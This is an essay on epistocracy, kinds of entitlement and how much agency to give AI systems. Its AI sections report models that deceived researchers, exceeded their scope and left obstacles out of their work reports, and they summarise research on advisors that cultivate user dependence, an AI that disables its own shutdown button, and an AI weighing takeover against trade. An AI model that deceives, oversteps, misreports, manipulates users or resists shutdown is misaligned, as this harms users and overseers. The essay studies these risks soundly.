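Much here also depends on whether the standard of competence can rise. Jefferson and colleagues consider the objection that enhanced scientists would invent things so quickly that even enhanced citizens would struggle to understand policy. Unenhanced citizens would struggle more. If a competent voter is someone who can follow the issues of the day, Ann could go from competent to incompetent without forgetting anything. Gentzel's reply wouldn't help her, because Ben would be excluding her to protect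 himself rather than her.

An electorate can also be more reliable than its members because, as Jefferson and colleagues note, individual errors may cancel out if they are random. Suppose 1,001 ordinary voters face a question with two possible answers, and each is right 52% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, which is better than a lone genius who is right 85% of the time. But if each voter is right only 48% of the time, perhaps because of a common prejudice, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time. If 101 enhanced voters were each right 70% of the time, again independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. The benefit of pooling judgements is therefore a good reason not to give all the power to one enhanced person, but it does little to justify preferring an ordinary electorate to an enhanced one.

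### Why knowing best doesn't make someone the boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that knowing better gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to it is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund says that his morally wise mother might make better political decisions than economists would, but that she still wouldn't be entitled to rule anyone.

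Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) argues that the argument from expertise to authority lacks a principle connecting the two. It proposes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept that claim. Reasonable people can disagree about who the political experts are, so the essay concludes that epistocracy fails this test.

Brennan avoids the fallacy by claiming only that incompetence disqualifies people from power, not that expertise is sufficient for it. A judge who dismisses a drunk juror, for example, doesn't make the sober jurors the defendant's bosses. But somebody must still decide which voters are incompetent, and reasonable people can disagree about that too.

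Caplan replies in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thinks that Estlund's test is close to circular. Mulligan argues that the same kind of objection would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. A defender of Estlund can say that giving everyone one vote is easier to justify than giving some people more, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that someone else is their superior. But this treats equality as the starting point, which is part of what Caplan disputes.

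Two other replies to epistocracy don't depend on Estlund's test. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that different procedures may make different options feasible. If people cooperate more willingly with laws they had a say in, a democracy might be able to choose between policies worth 10, 8 and 5, and pick the one worth 8. Experts who ruled without consent might have only policies worth 7 and 4, and would do worse than the democracy even if they picked the better one. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying experts helps people only if they can identify the experts and follow their instructions more easily than they could work out what to do for themselves. Ann may see that Ben is cleverer than she is but still be unable to tell whether his orders are wise or self-serving.

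Enhancement would weaken one part of Estlund's case. If Ben beats Ann on every test, she can't reasonably deny that he reasons better. But she can still doubt that he knows how to divide land fairly between enhanced and ordinary people, because that is partly a moral question and he has a stake in the answer. Jefferson and colleagues note that people can use greater intelligence to serve their own biases. Estlund's objection is therefore weakest for technical questions where everyone wants the same result, and strongest where the two groups' interests conflict.

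Jefferson and colleagues are more optimistic about enhanced voters. Studies suggest that better-informed citizens tend to be more tolerant and more active in politics, and when one group pushes for competent economic management, others usually benefit too. But they don't think enhancing only the leaders would be enough. Ordinary voters might not elect them, and somebody would have to watch them for corruption, which takes considerable ability. They therefore see good reasons for widespread enhancement, though they think enhancing just one group could also benefit society. If only one group were enhanced and it used Brennan's argument to exclude everyone else from voting, it would remove the voters with the most reason to watch it.

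Still, Estlund's argument doesn't always rule out government by the enhanced. He says that "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. If enhanced people built a long public record of decisions that all reasonable people accepted as wise and fair, their claim might pass his test.

### Four kinds of entitlement

The question of whether more intelligent people should have more rights has no single answer, because entitlements differ in what they are for.

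| Kind | Examples | Whether intelligence is a relevant ground |
|---|---|---|
| Protections that everyone holds | Not being killed, tortured or enslaved | No |
| Liberties gained at a threshold | Marrying, signing contracts, refusing medical treatment | Only for reaching the threshold |
| Permissions tied to tested skill | Driving, flying, performing surgery | Only through its effect on the skill |
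| Authority over others | Judging, governing, voting | As evidence of how well someone would use it, but not enough by itself |

A toddler has the protections but not the liberties. For example, she has a right not to be cut open, but unlike an adult, she can't waive it by agreeing to an operation. Ben gains nothing in the first two rows by being cleverer than Ann, as long as she understands her own choices.

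Licensing Ann and Ben differently doesn't have to rank them, because a licensing test measures whether someone can do a particular job safely. Ben might fail a driving test that Ann passes. If only enhanced surgeons could safely perform some very difficult operations, it would be reasonable to refuse Ann a licence for them, just as a hospital today refuses one to a brilliant mathematician.

A society can also make skill a condition of holding authority without making it the source of that authority. Many countries require judges to have legal training, but a trained lawyer becomes a judge only when someone appoints or elects them. A society could likewise limit certain technical posts to people with Ben's abilities and still let everyone choose who fills them and remove those who do badly.

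Voting is harder to classify. It gives each voter a tiny share of authority over everyone else, yet most countries grant it at a certain age without a test. One good reason not to test voters is that a vote also protects the person who has it, since governments have less reason to care about people who can't vote them out. Ann would keep some of this protection under Mill's scheme of extra votes, but none if Brennan excluded her. But Mill's scheme conflicts more openly with Carter's opacity respect, because it measures abilities above the minimum, while Brennan could say that he checks only the minimum.

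A society could also misuse licences to reach Wikler's result one step at a time. If Ann needed licences to rent a flat, use the roads and open a bank account, and nobody could pass the tests without an enhancement, she would have little more freedom than someone with a guardian, even though no court had found her incompetent. To prevent this, a society would have to require licences only for activities that endanger other people, and make sure anyone who failed a test had another way to get what they needed.

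## How much agency to give AI systems

People already decide how much scope to act they give AI systems. A user may let one read email, spend money, run code or delete files. People usually grant this scope because it is useful to them. Some future systems might also have a claim to it because they count morally in their own right, whether or not anyone else benefits.

Each reason needs its own kind of evidence. Testers can judge whether wide permissions are useful by measuring how often a system does what its users want, how often it oversteps, and how easily someone can undo the damage. These measurements don't show whether the system feels anything or has interests of its own. Tax software may be perfectly reliable without having any interests, and a newborn has interests but can't be trusted to manage money.

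The reason for giving an AI system scope to act also affects how freely people can take that scope away. If the system has it only because it is useful, its users can withdraw it as freely as a hospital can stop using a scanner. If the system has a claim of its own, they would need a reason that took its losses into account. Even then, a machine with a right not to suffer needlessly might have no right to run a power station.

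### Why cleverer systems aren't always more trustworthy

A trustworthy system uses its abilities within the limits people set and reports honestly on what it has done. Intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because a system that is better at achieving its goals is also better at finding ways around restrictions. But a more intelligent system can still be trustworthy, since it may also understand better what a restriction is for.

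In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which looked like a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI shelved the model in late September. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done (quoted in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

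In other cases, the newer model did better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In October it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that Terra stays within scope more often than its predecessor and is more honest about its limitations. Terra also meets the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for dangerous hacking ability.

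OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

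These comparisons come mostly from a company testing its own products, and the models differ in training as well as ability, so the results can't isolate the effect of greater intelligence. They are still enough to show that people shouldn't infer a model's reliability from its ability.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on the job. Suppose a cautious system completes 90% of its tasks and oversteps once in 1,000 tasks, while a cleverer one completes 99% and oversteps once in 100. Over 10,000 tasks, the cleverer system completes 900 more and oversteps 90 more times. It is the better choice only if one overstep does less harm than ten completed tasks do good. That may be true of copying invoices into accounting software, but probably not of running a power grid.

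A system's scope can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memories, describes how, over many routine purchases, a stored preference for fast checkout can turn into permission to buy things without asking. Existing tests give such agents higher scores for following preferences more closely, and none gives credit to an agent that rightly stops applying a stored preference.

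### Ceilings on agency

If intelligence isn't the right thing to limit, regulators could try to limit a system's tendency to act by itself. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring this tendency separately from intelligence. They call it agency, though it is closer to a profile of agenthood than to scope. It has three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision across tasks.
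- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first approach fails.

Boddy and Joseph hope to measure the dimensions of agency from the activity inside a language model. Earlier researchers trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that pick out a feature from this activity, to detect a model's estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class. They could change the estimate by shifting the activity. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on each dimension of agency. A user would set a slider for a dimension such as independence between −1 and 1. One probe would measure the present level, and a controller would adjust the activity until the measurement matched the slider.

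Regulators could test systems before release and set different limits on their agency for different jobs. A system that ran critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. The law would forbid further development or use of systems above some ceiling of agency.

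Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments and say that their approach still needs testing. *Right vs. Right* (2024) offers slight support for separating agency from intelligence. It gave language models dilemmas between two values and checked whether they changed their choice when the prompt stated the opposite preference. Larger models weren't consistently more or less rigid than smaller ones. But these were 2024 models, size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and refusing to switch sides in a dilemma is a narrow kind of rigidity. Persistence is harder to separate from intelligence, because finding another route after a failure takes intelligence, so limiting persistence would partly limit intelligence too.

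The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023) looked instead at features of conversation, such as whether a model states a clear preference and gives reasons for it. A chatbot that argued firmly for a blue chair would score well on these even if it never acted without a prompt. A single legal ceiling would need weights for combining the dimensions, which Dung's profile of agency also lacked.

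Low scores aren't always safer. A system with no rigid preferences might drop its safety rules as easily as a trivial preference if a malicious web page contained instructions to do so. Regulators would need to limit some preferences and require others.

A ceiling of this kind also wouldn't limit scope. A system that gives up easily but has the passwords to a power grid could do more damage than a persistent one on an isolated computer. Limits on access address this more directly. For example, OpenAI planned to restrict GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers at first. Such limits don't require agreement on what agency is, but someone still has to notice when a system gets around them.

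### Helpful systems and shrinking choices

People could also lose agency to a system that stays within its permissions. Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew gave an early version of this argument in 2023, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People's intentions aren't fixed. Biology and society shape them, and AI systems that recommend actions will shape them too.
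2. A system that aims to fulfil people's intentions can succeed by changing the world to fit the intentions, or by changing the intentions to fit the world.
3. With enough optimisation, changing the intentions becomes the simpler solution, and people end up wanting fewer and more predictable things.
4. People have no reliable inner alarm for this, since they can feel in control when something else is causing their choices.
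5. So a system can deplete people's agency while doing what they intend at each step, and without seeking power for itself.

This is why the three researchers proposed a separate penalty for the loss of agency. In their simulations, AI agents that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They anticipated the objection that respecting people's intentions already includes preserving their agency, since someone who asks an AI to cure cancer obviously doesn't intend to lose control of their life. They answered that such an important requirement has to be explicit.

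If step 2 scores a system on people's intentions at the moment of scoring, the system has an incentive to change those intentions. Using the intentions people had before they met the system removes that incentive, but then the system would also ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how people could lose control even if their goals stayed the same. This could happen with an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. For example, someone who asks for driving directions and finds them usually right may stop checking them. A year later, they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

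In the model, a person follows the advice on some fraction of occasions, which we can call their reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each message:

new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + boost × (1 − old reliance)

The advisor tries to maximise approval, and people who rely on it more are assumed to approve of it more. Unlike plain answers, flattering or dependence-building messages increase reliance, but they are slightly less useful, so they earn less approval at the time. Whether the advisor cultivates reliance therefore depends on how long it has to make up for the lost approval.

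Oberman gives an example in which a cultivating message costs 0.1 of approval and closes 1% of the gap to full reliance. Each 0.01 of reliance earns 0.01 of approval in every later round, reliance doesn't decay, and the advisor values each round 5% less than the one before. Starting from no reliance, we can work out what one such message in the first round is worth:

- In a session of 15 rounds, it earns 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^14), or about 0.097. This is less than 0.1, so the advisor gives only plain answers.
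- In a session of 16 rounds, it earns about 0.102, so the advisor starts cultivating.

If the session never ends, a message earns up to 0.19 times the remaining gap. The advisor then keeps cultivating until reliance reaches about 47%, which takes 64 messages. If it valued each round only 1% less than the one before, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%. The advisor has the same intelligence and the same goal in each case. Oberman concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence.

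Oberman also compares safeguards. Checking that no single message has too much influence doesn't work, because reliance builds up over many messages that each pass the check. An externally imposed cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but the advisor may still try to reach the cap. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither the cap nor the memory wipes can undo earlier harm, such as the loss of a farm sold on bad advice, or stop people's skills from fading through disuse.

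The cap also has to be very low to guarantee much in general. With the same 5% discount, a person's total payoff can be at most 20, and Oberman's bound on the loss is 400 times the cap. Capping reliance at 1% therefore limits the loss to 4, a fifth of the maximum payoff, while a 5% cap gives a bound of 20, which is the entire maximum and so guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds, so losses may be much smaller in practice.

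The model is not based on data from real users. It also leaves out one of the best effects of advice, which is helping people make better plans of their own. For example, a driver may infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. If an adviser teaches as well as directs, people could rely on it more and still be able to do more without it. Anyone applying the model would have to find out whether the adviser increased people's reliance on it more than their ability to do things without it.

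### Whether people and machines compete for agency

Machines can sometimes gain agency without leaving less for people. If an AI and a person want the same piece of land, one of them has to go without, but a new medicine can expand what both can do. The hard case is an AI assistant whose research increases its own power more than that of the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power is rising too.

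How much agency to give AI systems depends partly on how we measure human power. Suppose an assistant's research raises Ann's power from 3 bits to 4, and its own from 6 to 10. She can now attain 16 goals instead of 8. Goal-attainment power counts this as a gain because it is calculated from the AI's expected behavior, and this AI is expected to help. But suppose the AI could now block all but four of those goals, whereas before it could block none. Like the servant with a kind master, Ann can attain the other 12 only as long as the AI chooses not to block them. Measured by what she can secure whatever the AI does, which is close to Oberman's standard, her power has fallen from 3 bits to 2.

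So both could gain power in ordinary circumstances while Ann became less secure. A limit on what the AI could block would protect her, even if it left the AI much more powerful than her. Giving them the same number of bits might not protect her, because an AI with 4 bits could still do a lot of harm if one of its 16 goals was to lock her in.

An AI that cared only about human power might resist a limit like this. Heitzig and Potham model an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons, and a person who can attain more goals while the AI is running. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently disempower the person. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button, or the AI's help makes too large a difference to their power. So an assistant could become harder to switch off as it became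 more useful.

One proposal for making people less dependent on an AI is to design it to assume that there is always a small chance it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. The AI would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it. This might help, but the designers would have to choose the probability, and if they set it too low, people would be almost as dependent as before.

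### Equal shares for minds that can copy themselves

If an AI had the same moral status as Ann, some of what we owe to persons would be easy to extend to it. A million minds can all have a right not to be tortured without any of them having less of it. But each new claimant to land, computer time or voting power reduces everyone else's share.

Suppose Ann and the AI are dividing 12 hours of computer time, and the AI can split and merge like the mind Schwitzgebel imagined. Equal shares give them six hours each. If the AI first makes two copies of itself, four minds get three hours each, and the AI has nine hours once it merges with its copies. Ann can't do the same, since having a child takes nine months and produces a different person with different aims.

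In voting, for example, it matters a lot whether a copy of an AI counts as a new mind. Suppose 100 people share a town with one AI, which makes 899 copies of itself. The table compares possible voting rules.

| Rule | Votes for the AI and its copies |
|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 900 out of 1,000 |
| One vote for each original mind, shared with its copies | 1 out of 101 |
| Copies can vote after 18 years | 1 out of 101 at first, then 900 out of 1,000 |
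| One permitted copy for each mind | 2 out of 102 |
| Separate votes of humans and digital minds, which must both approve | All the digital votes and none of the human ones |

Sharing a vote among copies removes the incentive to make copies for political gain. This seems fair when the copies are a minute old and agree about everything, but much less fair after 50 years, when one of them may have its own friends, work and opinions and still only a 900th of a vote. We don't make identical twins share a vote, although they began as one embryo. The rule could let copies earn separate votes as they diverged, but then they would have an incentive to fake differences, and somebody would have to judge which differences were real.

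A waiting period treats copies more like children. It prevents an AI from winning next week's election by copying itself tonight, but a patient AI could still take over in 18 years. Permits prevent this by limiting the number of copies directly. But they also restrict something close to reproduction, and they work only if nobody can make copies secretly or in another country. If permits were for sale, a rich mind could gain votes by buying permits to copy itself.

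Requiring both humans and digital minds to approve each law would protect whichever group was outnumbered. But each group could then block any law the other wanted, including urgent ones. It would also be unclear which group a person belonged to if they had replaced most of their brain with a computer. A narrower version would require both groups' approval only for laws that changed a group's basic rights. This seems the most promising compromise if the copying of digital minds can't be controlled, though ordinary decisions would still need some other rule.

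### Legal persons and voters

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, though they can't vote and few people think they feel pain. Governments could therefore give AI systems legal personhood without settling their moral status. They can also refuse it in advance, as Utah did in a 2024 law that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

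One argument for personhood is about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI may have goals that people don't share. People would then have a reason to shut it down, and it would have a reason to disempower them first.
2. Each side would be safer striking first, even though both would do better with peace.
3. If the AI could own property and enforce contracts, both sides could gain from trading over a long period.
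4. These gains would give both of them a reason to keep the peace.

The argument holds only if the AI values trade more than an attempt to take over. Suppose trade is worth 100 to it, a successful takeover 150 and a failed one nothing. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 75, so the AI trades. With an 80% chance, an attempt is worth 120, so it tries to take over. Property rights might even raise its chance of success, because it could use its profits to buy more computers. They are therefore most useful as protection against a takeover while the AI is still too weak to gain more by attempting one.

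Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed legal personhood for machines in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), largely because it would be difficult to hold an electronic person accountable. A manufacturer could let its AI sign risky contracts, leaving injured customers to sue a legal person with no money. Compulsory insurance would help compensate them, but it wouldn't deter an AI that didn't mind losing a case. An AI that cared about keeping its property might be easier to deter, but its makers could move the money or the software before a court acted.

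The best case for also giving digital minds the vote is that those with a person's moral status would live under laws that could lead to their erasure, and voting would help protect them. On most accounts that base moral status on capacities, it would be hard to justify denying them this protection merely because they run on computers.

Besides copying minds, a company could design a million that sincerely supported its favourite party. Each might understand the issues, meet any fair test of competence and vote without pressure from anyone, so a secret ballot wouldn't help. Parents also shape their children's politics, but they can't choose the result in advance or produce a million children who all agree. Until someone can tell whether a mind reached its own opinions or its maker chose them, there is a good case for giving digital minds legal protections and a public advocate, but not votes.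 But an advocate can be ignored, so not having a vote would be a serious loss to any digital mind that really was Ann's equal.
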